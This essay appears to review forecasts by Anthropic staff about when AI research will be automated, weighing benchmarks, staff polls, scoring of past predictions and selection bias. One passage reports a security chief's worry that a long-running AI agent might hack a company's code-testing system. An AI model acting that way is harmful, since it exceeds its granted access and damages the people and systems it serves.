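The largest gains were on the training-speed task. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast, and six months later Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast. Opus 4.6 reached 30 times and Mythos Preview 52. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Mythos's speedup is thirteen times that, but the comparison covers only a day's work, and a person might get much further in a week. The program also runs on an ordinary processor, whereas companies train their best models on many thousands of specialised chips, where different problems arise.

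Clark had less evidence about kernels, the low-level code that controls how a chip carries out operations such as multiplying matrices. Better kernels make every later experiment cheaper, so writing them is a direct way for AI to speed up AI research. But no benchmark of kernel design had become popular enough for him to plot progress, and he conceded that the work suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result.

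He also cited METR's time horizons, which had risen from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Much of an AI researcher's day goes to tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, which now fell within that range.

### Whether AI research needs new ideas

The benchmarks show AI doing many parts of the job. To get from there to no human involvement, Clark argues that AI research is mostly like building with Lego, not like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and make it bigger again. Clark thinks most progress comes from this patient, unglamorous work, and only rarely from an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

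AI is already good at much of that work, and longer time horizons let it combine those tasks. Agents can also manage other agents, with some directing or criticising while others do the engineering. Clark concludes that AI could probably advance itself even without radical ideas, though more slowly than with them.

The weak point in Clark's argument is the step from AI doing most of the research to AI doing all of it. The claim that research is mostly engineering better supports a forecast of very fast research than one of research without people. Elsewhere in the essay, Clark applies Amdahl's law to the economy. Under this law, when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that don't speed up limit the overall speed. The same is true of AI research. If people spend 1% of their research time on ideas and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes at most a hundred times as fast. If ideas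 take 10% of the time, the limit is ten times. Either speedup would be astonishing, but AI R&D would still not be automated, because people would be supplying the ideas.

Clark responds to this by claiming that scaling and fixing can continue without new ideas. His essay doesn't show this, though he may be right. Kaplan has since said that better algorithms account for more of the recent progress than computing power does. That strengthens Clark's case if those algorithms were mostly thousands of small adjustments, but weakens it if most of the gains came from a few surprising ideas.

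Clark acknowledged that he had seen little creativity from AI by May. A team of mathematicians had used a Gemini model to try to solve about 700 of the problems left by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and judged one interesting. Clark also cited Move 37, a startling move by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 match of the board game Go. He thought it was a slightly bad sign that AI had not produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since.

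Clark's last argument was that so much money was going into automating AI research that people should expect at least some progress. OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. The argument is fair, but it gives no reason to expect full automation by 2028 rather than 2032.

### The creativity test after May 2026

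Clark gave 2027 only a 30% chance because he thought AI research needed some creativity, which AI had not yet shown "in a transformative and major way". This claim is the most useful one in the essay for checking his reasoning, and developments in mathematics tested it within months.

One result came from a start-up called Physical Superintelligence, which ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. Clark writes in *Import AI 480* that the system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open question since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof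 from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

It would be odd to keep saying that AI lacks creativity in mathematics, but mathematics differs from AI research in two ways. First, Lean can check a proof with little computing power, so a system can try a thousand approaches and discard 999. Testing an idea about how to train a large model often means training one, which ties up expensive chips for weeks, so a system can try only a few ideas and has to choose them well. Second, people had already picked out the Riemann hypothesis as worth proving, whereas an AI that ran its own research would have to decide which questions deserved the effort.

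"Research taste" is researchers' term for the ability to make good choices in their work. P-Zero Research, a company, tried to measure part of it with TasteVal, a benchmark of eight AI development tasks. In each task, the AI receives a fixed problem, designs experiments, interprets the results and designs more experiments. The company compared AI models with 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, presumably meaning that its choices helped as much as having 2.3 times the computing power. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. The model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts per attempt. Because the problems are fixed, TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to choose what to work on.

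Clark changed his forecast because of TasteVal and the mathematics together. On 12 October, he wrote in *Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026) that he now thought full recursive self-improvement, his term for what his May essay called automated AI R&D, was more likely to become possible in 2027. He had previously thought 2028 more likely. He wrote this before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Clark gave no new percentage, and his old ones don't quite match his description of them. In May he had put 30% on 2027 and "60%+" on the end of 2028, which leaves 30% for 2028 itself, so only the plus sign made 2028 more likely than 2027. Taken literally, his October statement could therefore mean a change of a few percentage points. He more likely meant that his median had moved into 2027, which would put the chance for that year above 50%.

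The time horizons rightly moved Clark less. In May he had quoted the METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra's view that it was not unreasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of 2026. In November METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks changed, but 27 hours is still far below 100. If the horizon keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours around the end of September 2028. The March figures, which showed slower doubling, gave almost the same month. The new measurement therefore fits Clark's original date and adds no support for 2027.

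Like Clark, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extrapolated from AI's progress in mathematics to AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have guessed superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. After watching AI's progress in fields where computers can check the answers, he came to think that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years off. His change of mind carries some weight because he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI was held back by its poor ability to learn on the job. But he and Clark were reacting to many of the same events, so their views are not independent evidence.

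### Objections

#### The benchmarks lean the same way

Clark responds to complaints about benchmarks by saying that he knows their flaws and relies on the trend across all of them. This works when the flaws differ, because errors from bad labels in one test and leaked answers in another may roughly cancel. It doesn't work when the tests share a flaw, and nearly all of Clark's tests use tasks that a program can score. A sixth test of that kind would make the trend look firmer without making it more relevant to the parts of research that nobody can score.

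Clark also reports tests on which AI does badly. In his November newsletters, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 36% of a set of games and web tasks in which it had to act in real time. Models scored closer to 70% or 80% when the clock stopped while they thought. These failures probably matter little for his forecast, since an AI that designs experiments usually has time to think. ProgramBench matters more. An AI must rebuild a whole piece of software, such as a database, from the finished program and its manual. Every model scored zero when the benchmark came out in May. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 had completely rebuilt 18.5% of the programs and had passed more than 95% of the tests on 70.5% of them. Clark expects models to have nearly mastered ProgramBench by the end of 2027.

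#### Chips may run short

If AI takes over the researchers' work, the supply of chips could limit research, because thousands of AI researchers working around the clock would all need chips to run experiments. The May essay says little about this except that frontier models are expensive.

Clark has since covered evidence for and against his forecast. At Mirendil, a start-up that aims to automate AI research, one researcher working with AI trained a decent coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. Clark thinks the same job would have taken a team of ten or more a year earlier. The company says it has not reached "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement". The project looks close to the small proof of concept that Clark expected, except that it still needed a human researcher. But the model fell short of Kimi K3, the best of the Chinese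 models in the comparison, and a successor to a frontier model would cost far more.

Clark summarises an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, which found that ten times as many agents achieve only about three to five times as much, because they get in each other's way. If the same rate held for another tenfold increase, a hundred times as many agents would achieve 9 to 25 times as much. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore can't speed up its work without limit by running more copies. Ord had hoped for a lower figure, though, and thinks this one makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

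#### An insider who cites public data

Clark's essay relies on public evidence, so readers can check his argument. He also helps run a company that has unreleased models and detailed records of its own work, and readers can't tell whether that private evidence was stronger or weaker than what he cited.

His private experience must have influenced the number anyway. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes returning from paternity leave in late February to find that some colleagues had stopped writing code and now spent their time managing Claude and checking its work. Anthropic published some of its internal measurements in June, and they were consistent with his account. METR later spent three months embedded in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as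 they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that it had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders now have some reason to believe that Clark was not leaving out bad news.

Some readers may still doubt Clark's motives. Axios called the launch of his institute's research agenda, in the same week as the forecast, "also a positioning play", because Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible AI company. Clark replied that the aim had always been to tell the whole story, good and bad. He also has a fortune at stake, which Forbes put at $15.5 billion in September, according to Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026). The same article says that when he left his job as a reporter at Bloomberg in August 2016, he told a colleague that AI mattered more than anything else. He had no AI fortune then, so money can't explain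 why he first believed this, although it might make the belief harder to give up.

#### The mood in San Francisco

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who calls himself a moderate on these questions, distrusts the environment in which such forecasts appear. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that the leading AI companies and the "frenetic, competitive culture" around them amplify any worry about AI. He recalls the loud safety debates of 2023 and 2024 and writes that "the primary risks then did not arrive in the forecasted timelines". He thinks anxious people become even more anxious when they see thousands of agents working productively around them.

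Lambert was writing about OpenAI and Anthropic employees in general. His criticism partly fits Clark, who lives in that culture and whose colleagues read his draft. It is a reason to discount the whole group's confidence somewhat, but it does not identify a mistake in Clark's argument or change the CORE-Bench scores.

A reader called Jim objected more bluntly to Patel's essay, asking whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day, because "I do, and this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly agrees. He thinks it is naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. Jim's experience is good evidence about his own job but weaker evidence about AI research, where the people who use the tools also build them and a company will spend a fortune to save a week.

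### Clark's other dated predictions

Clark gave a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, two weeks after the essay, and ended it with a timetable that later circulated on social media. Clark printed it in his newsletter:

- November 2026: AI is good enough at biology to matter a great deal both for science and for the risk of biological weapons.
- April 2027: a team of humans and an AI system makes a discovery that will later win a Nobel Prize.
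- November 2027: autonomous companies earn tens of millions of dollars, and companies of humans and AI together earn hundreds of millions or billions.
- April 2028: two-legged robots begin to do useful work alongside human tradespeople.
- December 2028: AI systems can design their own successors autonomously.

*Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026), written by an audience member, misstates the second prediction. It says Clark predicted that a joint team would win the Nobel Prize in April 2027, but he predicted only the discovery, not the prize. Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery, so nobody will be able to judge the prediction for a long time. The notes also record him saying that some people would find December 2028 conservative.

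The first date has passed, and the prediction broadly came true, though "highly relevant" is such a loose standard that the prediction could hardly have failed. By October Clark could point to viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI and to drugs in trials that AI had largely designed.

The timetable also has no probabilities, so it looks more certain than it is. In his essay, Clark gave its last line a probability of about 60%. If all five lines had that probability and were independent, the chance of all five coming true would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. They are not independent, because faster AI progress would make each of them more likely, so the real figure is higher. Still, some of the lines will probably be wrong even if Clark's judgement is excellent.

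Clark still held to 2028 that June, when he spoke at a live event in New York. The host, Wisdom of Crowds, summarized his view as recursive self-improvement this decade, with 2028 as the year he would name "if pressed".

Clark made his boldest statement on 17 October, in the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok. He told the economists and officials there that "the singularity is here" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who used the word for a point at which intelligence greater than ours drives progress and our old models of the world stop working. Clark's own definition is milder. He defines the singularity as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them, and he thinks its early stages have begun. He said that AI was contributing to its own development, but not that it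 had automated its own research.

Most of the lecture was about science. The world has about ten million scientists, and Clark asked what would happen if they could direct a billion virtual ones, or a hundred each. He expected this to cause a shortage of laboratories and equipment. He also said that companies like Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to keep over AI-driven AI research, and that it would probably need rules. Kaplan had placed the decision about oversight between 2027 and 2030.

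### More cautious about growth than about AI

Clark has been much more restrained about AI's effect on the economy. In March 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years (Conversations with Tyler, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, 2025). Clark gave 3% a year as his low case and 5% as his high case, compared with a recent average of about 2.2%. Others in AI talk about 20% or 30%, which Cowen called absurd.

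Clark's reasons still hold up well. He expected AI to create a part of the economy that starts small but grows extremely fast, while large sectors such as healthcare change slowly. He also thought AI researchers underestimate the difficulty of the physical world, where they run into "10,000 problems that they thought were paper cuts". Self-driving cars had met such problems. He had also just read a paper in which the best robot hand succeeded 60% of the time, and he would not buy a robot butler that held his baby with that success rate.

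This is consistent with a 60% chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so it avoids most of the small obstacles that slow AI's adoption elsewhere. A company could have AI that trains its own successors while hospitals, building sites and drug trials carry on at nearly their old speed.

By October 2026 Clark's economic figures had gone up, though by less than it seemed. He told the IMF audience that in one of Anthropic's simulations US output reached $44 trillion by 2030, if AI could do a broad range of tasks on its own and spread quickly. If the economy now produces about $32 trillion a year, it would have to grow by just over 8% a year for four years. He did not say whether the figure included inflation. If it does, and prices rise by 2–3% a year, real growth would be 5–6%, just above the high case he gave Cowen. His view of robots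 has changed more. A year after the remark about the butler, he predicted useful two-legged robots by April 2028.

Clark told Cowen that he had "consistently underestimated AI progress" and might be doing so again, but not all his statements about capability fit that description. That same month, he gave *Politico* a date of late 2026 or early 2027 for powerful AI. That is bolder than his forecast of May 2026, in which he gave automated AI R&D only a 30% chance by the end of 2027. If the date he gave *Politico* was his own view and not just the company's, he had become more cautious.

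He also told Cowen about a prediction in internal documents from 2024 that Claude would be doing most of the coding at Anthropic by about the time of the interview. He cited it as a forecast that came true and still surprised people. But by Anthropic's later figures, Claude had written very little of the company's code before February 2025, so it was probably not writing most of it a month later. His colleagues were right about the event but probably dated it several months too early. An error of that size would push automated AI R&D from late 2028 into 2029. By Clark's own rule, its absence at the end of 2028 would already have shown a fundamental deficiency in the technology.

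## Dated forecasts by researchers and other employees

Anthropic's other employees have published fewer forecasts than Kaplan, Mann and Clark, and most of theirs are less specific. But several were for only a year or so ahead, so enough time has passed to check them.

The most useful set of forecasts comes from Dwarkesh Patel's May 2025 podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, in which he talked to two friends who worked at Anthropic. Sholto Douglas was scaling up reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken was doing interpretability research. Patel regretted that the three had recorded no predictions when they spoke a year earlier, and Bricken told him to hold them accountable this time.

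### Forecasts that have come due

Douglas predicted that sometime between the end of 2025 and May 2026, coding agents would do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer". He also gave a more modest forecast of a couple of hours of competent, independent work. Bricken agreed but expected uneven results, since models could already save someone a whole day on routine website code.

The forecast came true by a wide margin. The blogger akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded a time horizon of 394 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and, 56 days later, 870 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Favaro and Clark put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which is lower but still more than a working day. Junior engineers also take longer over a task than the skilled people METR measures against, so GPT-5.2 may already have met the forecast. Newer models went much further. One Useful Thing, a newsletter about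 AI, describes a test in which the research group Epoch left Claude Opus 4.7 to work alone for 14 hours. At a cost of $251, the model built a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks.

Douglas did not say how often the agent had to succeed, and the time horizons assume a success rate of only 50%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, on software tasks whose results are easy to check, the best public models on 1 March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years, and a much shorter horizon at 90% reliability. If Douglas meant an agent that could do a day's work about half the time, he was too cautious by a factor of twenty or more on tasks of this kind, but his forecast was probably more accurate if he meant an agent that an employer could rely on.

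He also expected much more conclusive evidence by the end of 2025 of agents doing real engineering work. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. His reversal is anecdotal, but it fits what Clark found when he returned from leave in February, which was that some of his colleagues had stopped writing code. The forecast turned out right, though it was vague enough that it would have been hard to prove wrong.

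Patel then asked about computer use, where AI operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. He asked whether an agent could apply three effects in a row in Photoshop by May 2026. Douglas said "totally", and gave the same answer about booking flights. He was just as sure that an agent would reliably fill in company expense reports by the end of 2026.

Douglas was more cautious about taxes. He expected that by May 2026 an agent would be able to click through tax software, but he did not think the result would be very trustworthy. For the end of the year, he said it would depend on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train a model for it. Patel had already complained, rightly, that an answer like this was "not a real prediction". Outsiders can't see which tasks a company has decided to neglect, so if agents still did tax returns badly in 2027, Douglas could say that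 nobody had cared. He pointed out a similar loophole himself for computer use as a whole. He also said that he would be extremely surprised if there were no fairly robust computer-use agents by May 2026, and that in that case he would expect slower progress.

The Photoshop and flight forecasts, like the coding one, are hard to score because they don't specify a success rate, and that omission matters more here than it does for coding. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten can do the task, but few travellers would call the problem solved. Computer use seems to have stayed well behind coding. Clark reported poor scores on real-time games and web tasks, which are one sign of this, although those tasks demanded quick reactions and booking a flight does not.

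Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, probably expected AI "virtual employees" too soon. In April 2025, after interviewing him, Axios reported in *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025) that the company expected them to begin appearing on corporate networks within a year. They would have their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords, and far more autonomy than the agents of the time. Clinton was concerned about security, and asked who would be responsible if an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks hacked the system in which a company tests its new code.

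Exactly a year later, Wilkins (2026), in *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised*, called the forecast "dead wrong". His evidence was thin. He pointed to security failures, publicity stunts and a study arguing that AI agents could never be reliable, but he did not try to find out how many companies had virtual employees. He also overstated the forecast. In the original article, the reporter gives the date without quoting Clinton on it, and virtual employees would only "begin" to appear. Wilkins's headline had Anthropic promising that they would be "tearing through the business world".

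His verdict is still probably right. The forecast may well have come true if a trial at a single firm counts, but a forecast that weak would hardly justify warning every security team. Clinton described a system that worked for weeks with its own login. The long unattended runs reported in One Useful Thing lasted 14 hours for Opus 4.7 and 9 hours for Fable, though each produced more than a week's worth of human work.

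| Forecast | Due | Result | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas: coding agents do about a day of a junior engineer's work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Hit | If anything, too late |
| Douglas: much clearer evidence of agents doing real engineering | End of 2025 | Hit, but vague | None |
| Douglas: agents edit photos in several steps and book flights | May 2026 | No clear result | Unknown |
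| Clinton: virtual employees begin to appear in companies | April 2026 | Probable miss | Too early |

Two of these forecasts were right and one was probably wrong. Two older forecasts, both too early, add a little to this small record. Douglas told Patel that in 2024 he had expected agents to be somewhat better at computer use by May 2025 than they were. Anthropic's internal prediction that Claude would be doing most of the company's coding, which Clark described to Tyler Cowen, was early, probably by several months.

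So the coding forecasts have erred in both directions, while those for other office work have tended to be too early. One plausible reason is that a coding agent can run its program to see whether it works, and programmers can start using it the same day. A virtual employee also needs accounts, permissions and a manager willing to take the blame, which better training won't provide. This record probably justifies moving the staff's open forecasts for office work somewhat later and leaving those for AI research about where they are.

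### Automating office work

Douglas's most important open forecast is for a "drop-in white collar worker", an AI that a company could put to work much as it would a new hire. He thought this was very likely within two years (by May 2027) and "almost overdetermined" within five (by May 2030), but gave no percentages. He was slightly bolder than co-founder Kaplan, whose later forecast for white-collar work started at December 2027.

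Douglas's argument begins with reinforcement learning, which by 2025 had produced expert-level performance in mathematics and competitive programming, where a computer can check the answer. He saw no fundamental difference between those fields and using a computer in an office. Models could already see a screen and reason about what was on it, and the remaining difficulty was that success at office work is harder to score. He thought AI companies had made less progress on office tasks largely because they were short of people and coding was more valuable. Researchers also preferred to work on the kinds of intelligence they admired in each other, which rarely included skill with spreadsheets.

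Bricken added that even if AI progress stopped completely, he expected companies to automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on one job after another. Douglas agreed, because the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries.

The fallback pays off quickly for common jobs. Suppose gathering the data and training a model for one job costs $200 million. If 100,000 people do that job for $60,000 a year each, their salaries total $6 billion a year, and a model that replaced all of them would repay its cost in 12 days. If only 500 people do the job, their salaries total $30 million a year, and repaying the cost would take almost seven years. The fallback therefore supports a forecast that AI will do most office work, measured by number of workers, much better than a forecast that AI will do every kind of office job.

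It also assumes that a company can tell whether the AI has done the job well. Patel asked whether training would slow down as tasks got longer and feedback on success took longer to arrive. Bricken replied that people practise the hard parts of a task separately, and that models could do the same once they had the basics. Douglas thought long tasks were in some ways easier to judge, because a business either makes money or it doesn't. That is true, but a business that fails after a year gives the model one piece of feedback and little indication of which of its thousands of decisions was bad.

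Two earlier guests on the podcast had argued for longer timelines. They said progress so far had required enormous increases in computing power, which could not continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and eventually the size of the economy. If advanced AI had not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year would fall sharply. Douglas largely agreed with this about artificial general intelligence, citing the phrase "this decade or bust".

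For office work, however, Douglas and Bricken were confident even if progress stalled. Clark, by contrast, would take a missed forecast in 2028 as a sign that current technology is deficient. Suppose Douglas's "very likely" means 75% and his "overdetermined" means 95%. If May 2027 passes without a drop-in worker, the chance that one arrives in the next three years is (0.95 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 80%. A miss in 2027 would therefore do little to change his view, and the first good test of it comes in 2030.

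Drop-in workers might also be scarce at first. Douglas thought a severe shortage of chips for running AI models was highly likely in 2027 and 2028. Patel had estimated that the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, and would have 100 million by 2028, a figure he took from *AI 2027*. If each chip can do the thinking of one person, that gives 100 million AI workers. But Douglas calculated that an H100 could produce about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, and Patel cited a paper that put human thought at the equivalent of about ten. At those rates, each chip would do the work of 100 people, which gives the equivalent of ten billion workers. Douglas expected perhaps "tens of millions of geniuses". These estimates differ so widely that even someone who knew when the first drop-in worker would arrive would know very little about how many people it could replace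 that year.

In May 2024, a year before the podcast, Avital Balwit made a similar forecast about her own career. She was 25 and chief of staff to Dario Amodei, and she wrote in *My last three years of work* (Balwit, 2024) that the next three years might be the last few that she worked. She expected AI to do essentially anything a remote worker could do, and do it better. The magazine Palladium later changed the title to *My Last Five Years of Work*, which moves the apparent deadline from May 2027 to May 2029. Balwit may not have changed her mind, since editors often choose titles and the archived text with the "three years" opening already says that people in skilled manual jobs can expect to work for "much longer than five more years".

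Balwit hedged more than either title suggests. She wrote that her working life "might" end and that the technology, "should it arrive", would probably end employment as she knew it. She expected plumbers, electricians and hair stylists to go on working, and thought regulation would keep some people employed for longer in medicine and the civil service. She also expected customers to keep preferring a human in some jobs, such as priest or babysitter. Most of the essay is about whether people could be happy without work if they had enough money.

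Balwit based her forecast on scaling laws and compared making a model to baking a cake, with pretraining as the baking and later training as mostly frosting. She argued that when progress seems to stop, people should assume the next cake is still in the oven. This explains why a few quiet months mean little, but someone could use it to explain away a plateau of any length. Later training has also turned out to matter a great deal, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. Balwit had allowed for this by writing that the underlying cake mattered most "at least right now".

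Her own career will be a poor test of the forecast, because she could stop working in 2027 for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. In 2024 she wrote that she was not rich enough to retire, but Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and some early employees may no longer need a salary.

### Wide error bars and plans for this decade

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had worked at DeepMind, thinks people should be much less certain. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, wrote that he would not be surprised if, in three to five years (March 2028 to March 2030), language models did most or all economically useful thinking better than human experts. He also would not be surprised if in five years models were only cheaper and better in ordinary ways. He did not call either outcome likely and expected something in between.

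Carlini published this on 13 March 2025, a week before he started at Anthropic, and said he had no inside information, so his essay isn't evidence of what the company's unreleased models were like. Anthropic did, however, hire at least one prominent researcher who had just said publicly that AI progress might stall.

Carlini came to this position after being wrong about language models. Until about 2021 he regarded them as toys, and he was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. When models passed that limit, he looked for another and found none he trusted. Physics explains why a hot-air balloon cannot reach the moon, but no such law supports the limits that people propose for language models. Carlini listed several of these, such as the claims that models can't learn from a few examples or can't produce anything better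 than their training data, and noted that research had already partly refuted most of them.

He still believed that something fundamental would eventually stop the exponential growth, though he said he had "no earthly idea" what. He reasoned that engineers who scale up a technology by many orders of magnitude usually hit problems that nobody foresaw.

Carlini's best example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget when it was founded in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, to about 4%. Anyone extending that trend in 1965 would have expected bases on the moon. Within five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Carlini feared that AI progress similarly relied on rapidly rising spending, since the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens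 of millions five years later. If investors grew tired of hype and stopped paying, progress would slow even if the technology had not reached its limits.

For the opposite case, he compared AI to machine tools, which people use to build more precise machine tools. Models might improve their successors by writing code or by producing better training data. He thought it somewhat unlikely, but not something to dismiss, that models would directly drive the development of better ones and bring extremely fast progress.

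Carlini also said that if AI was heading for a plateau, he would expect more disappointing models like GPT-4.5, and little improvement from the training that follows pretraining. If it was heading for rapid growth, he would expect a paper or product within a year or two that showed how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one.

By December 2026 the evidence clearly favoured rapid growth. Later training had added a great deal, and Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms matter, the comparison with NASA is also weaker, because those algorithms would remain available after a budget cut. A plateau before 2030 is still possible, but it would now start from a much higher level than the one Carlini was considering.

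His essay gives a probability only for a narrower question. He offered to write a paper with anyone who could devise a set of tasks that were trivial for humans and that they were confident no model would soon solve. He put a 70% chance on models solving the tasks within a year or two, which is more confident than his general message of uncertainty might suggest. He described himself as a pessimist among San Francisco's alignment researchers but "the crazy one" among ordinary programmers.

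Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, assumed in a 2024 essay that transformative AI, if it is possible at all, "will probably be developed this decade". The essay, which he called the Checklist, sets out what a company like Anthropic would need to do for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. Bowman used "transformative AI" to mean AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI R&D, which is a much higher bar than Mann's economic Turing test.

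The "if" lowers the forecast a little. If someone is 90% sure that such AI is possible and thinks that, if so, it has a 70% chance of arriving this decade, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. With 80% and 60%, it is 48%, and that person should no longer say that it will probably arrive. Bowman did not give his own numbers. He called his assumptions plausible enough to plan around, not certain. A safety team may sensibly plan for an earlier date than it expects, since being ready too soon does less harm than being ready too late.

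Bowman also expected AI research to speed up so much after that point that substantially superhuman systems might follow within "a few months or years". In his plan, the safety team then has AI systems do much of the remaining research, in a stage he called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". Part of that stage had arrived early by late 2026, when AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably but could not yet replace every remote worker.

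How long this stage lasts may matter as much as when it begins. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thinks even a few months with roughly human-level AI could produce "millions of person-years" of work, much of which could go into safety before superintelligence arrives. The cautious version of Patel's chip estimate gives a similar figure, since ten million AI workers would do 2.5 million person-years of work in three months. But that would use every such chip in the world, and a single company has only a fraction of them. Karnofsky put the odds of things going well at about 50/50 even if humanity remained reckless.

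### Who publishes a forecast

Employees who publish forecasts are not a random sample of Anthropic's employees. Someone who thinks office work may end in three years has a more urgent reason to write about it, more to say, and a better chance of interesting an editor than a colleague who expects the same thing in 2050.

If employees who expect automated AI R&D early are even modestly more likely to publish forecasts, the published forecasts can badly misrepresent staff opinion. Imagine a company with 1,000 technical employees, of whom 300 expect automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 and 700 expect it later. If one in ten of the first group publishes a forecast and one in fifty of the second, readers will see 30 early forecasts and 14 late ones, and will conclude that about two-thirds of the staff expect it by then, when the true figure is 30%.

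The press then selects again when it chooses which forecasts to report. Less than three weeks after Balwit's essay appeared, Fortune (2024) ran a story that quoted her line about her last three years of work and presented her as one of a growing number of senior people in technology predicting their own replacement. An essay arguing for wide error bars does not suit that kind of story. Journalists also choose which forecasts to revisit. Wilkins marked the anniversary of Clinton's prediction because he thought it had failed, and a reader who relied on such articles would underrate the staff's record.

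Confidentiality may also keep some early forecasts out of print. The people who know most about unreleased models have the most to keep secret, so if those models are impressive, the best-informed early forecasts may go unpublished. Bowman noted that he was sharing his essay with permission and wrote that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of its major points. He didn't say whether the date was one of those points.

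The published forecasts are also less independent than they look. Douglas and Bricken answered Patel's questions together and mostly agreed, so their joint forecast for office work is weaker evidence than two separate forecasts would be. Bowman drew heavily on discussions with colleagues. Published essays and interviews can show which arguments circulate inside Anthropic, but finding out how many employees accept them would require asking those who don't publish.

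## Staff polls and internal measurements

Anthropic has polled staff who don't publish forecasts and measured some of their work. Most of the questions were about what its current models could do, not when anything would happen, so the answers are indirect evidence about timelines. But they come from people who used those models every day.

### The poll of 130 researchers

Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams in March 2026, according to its June essay *When AI builds itself*. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

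Counting only projects that staff would have done anyway keeps the answers from becoming absurd. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years for the same work. Anyone who counted all four years could claim an uplift of 48 for the month, although Anthropic would never have paid someone to spend that long on it.

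Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below four. It thinks many respondents may not have considered the details of the question, and it cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their true median uplift would be about 2.7. But part of the programmers' error came from inexperience with AI tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic.

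### Why four times the output is not four times the progress

Uplift is about how much a person produces, whereas progress is about how fast the models improve. Suppose a research result takes ten days, five of them spent working and five waiting for computers to finish an experiment. If AI makes the researcher four times as productive, the work takes a day and a quarter, but the wait still takes five days. The overall gain is:

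1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6

Even an infinitely fast researcher would only get results twice as fast. In practice, researchers can start a second project while they wait, but then both projects need chips.

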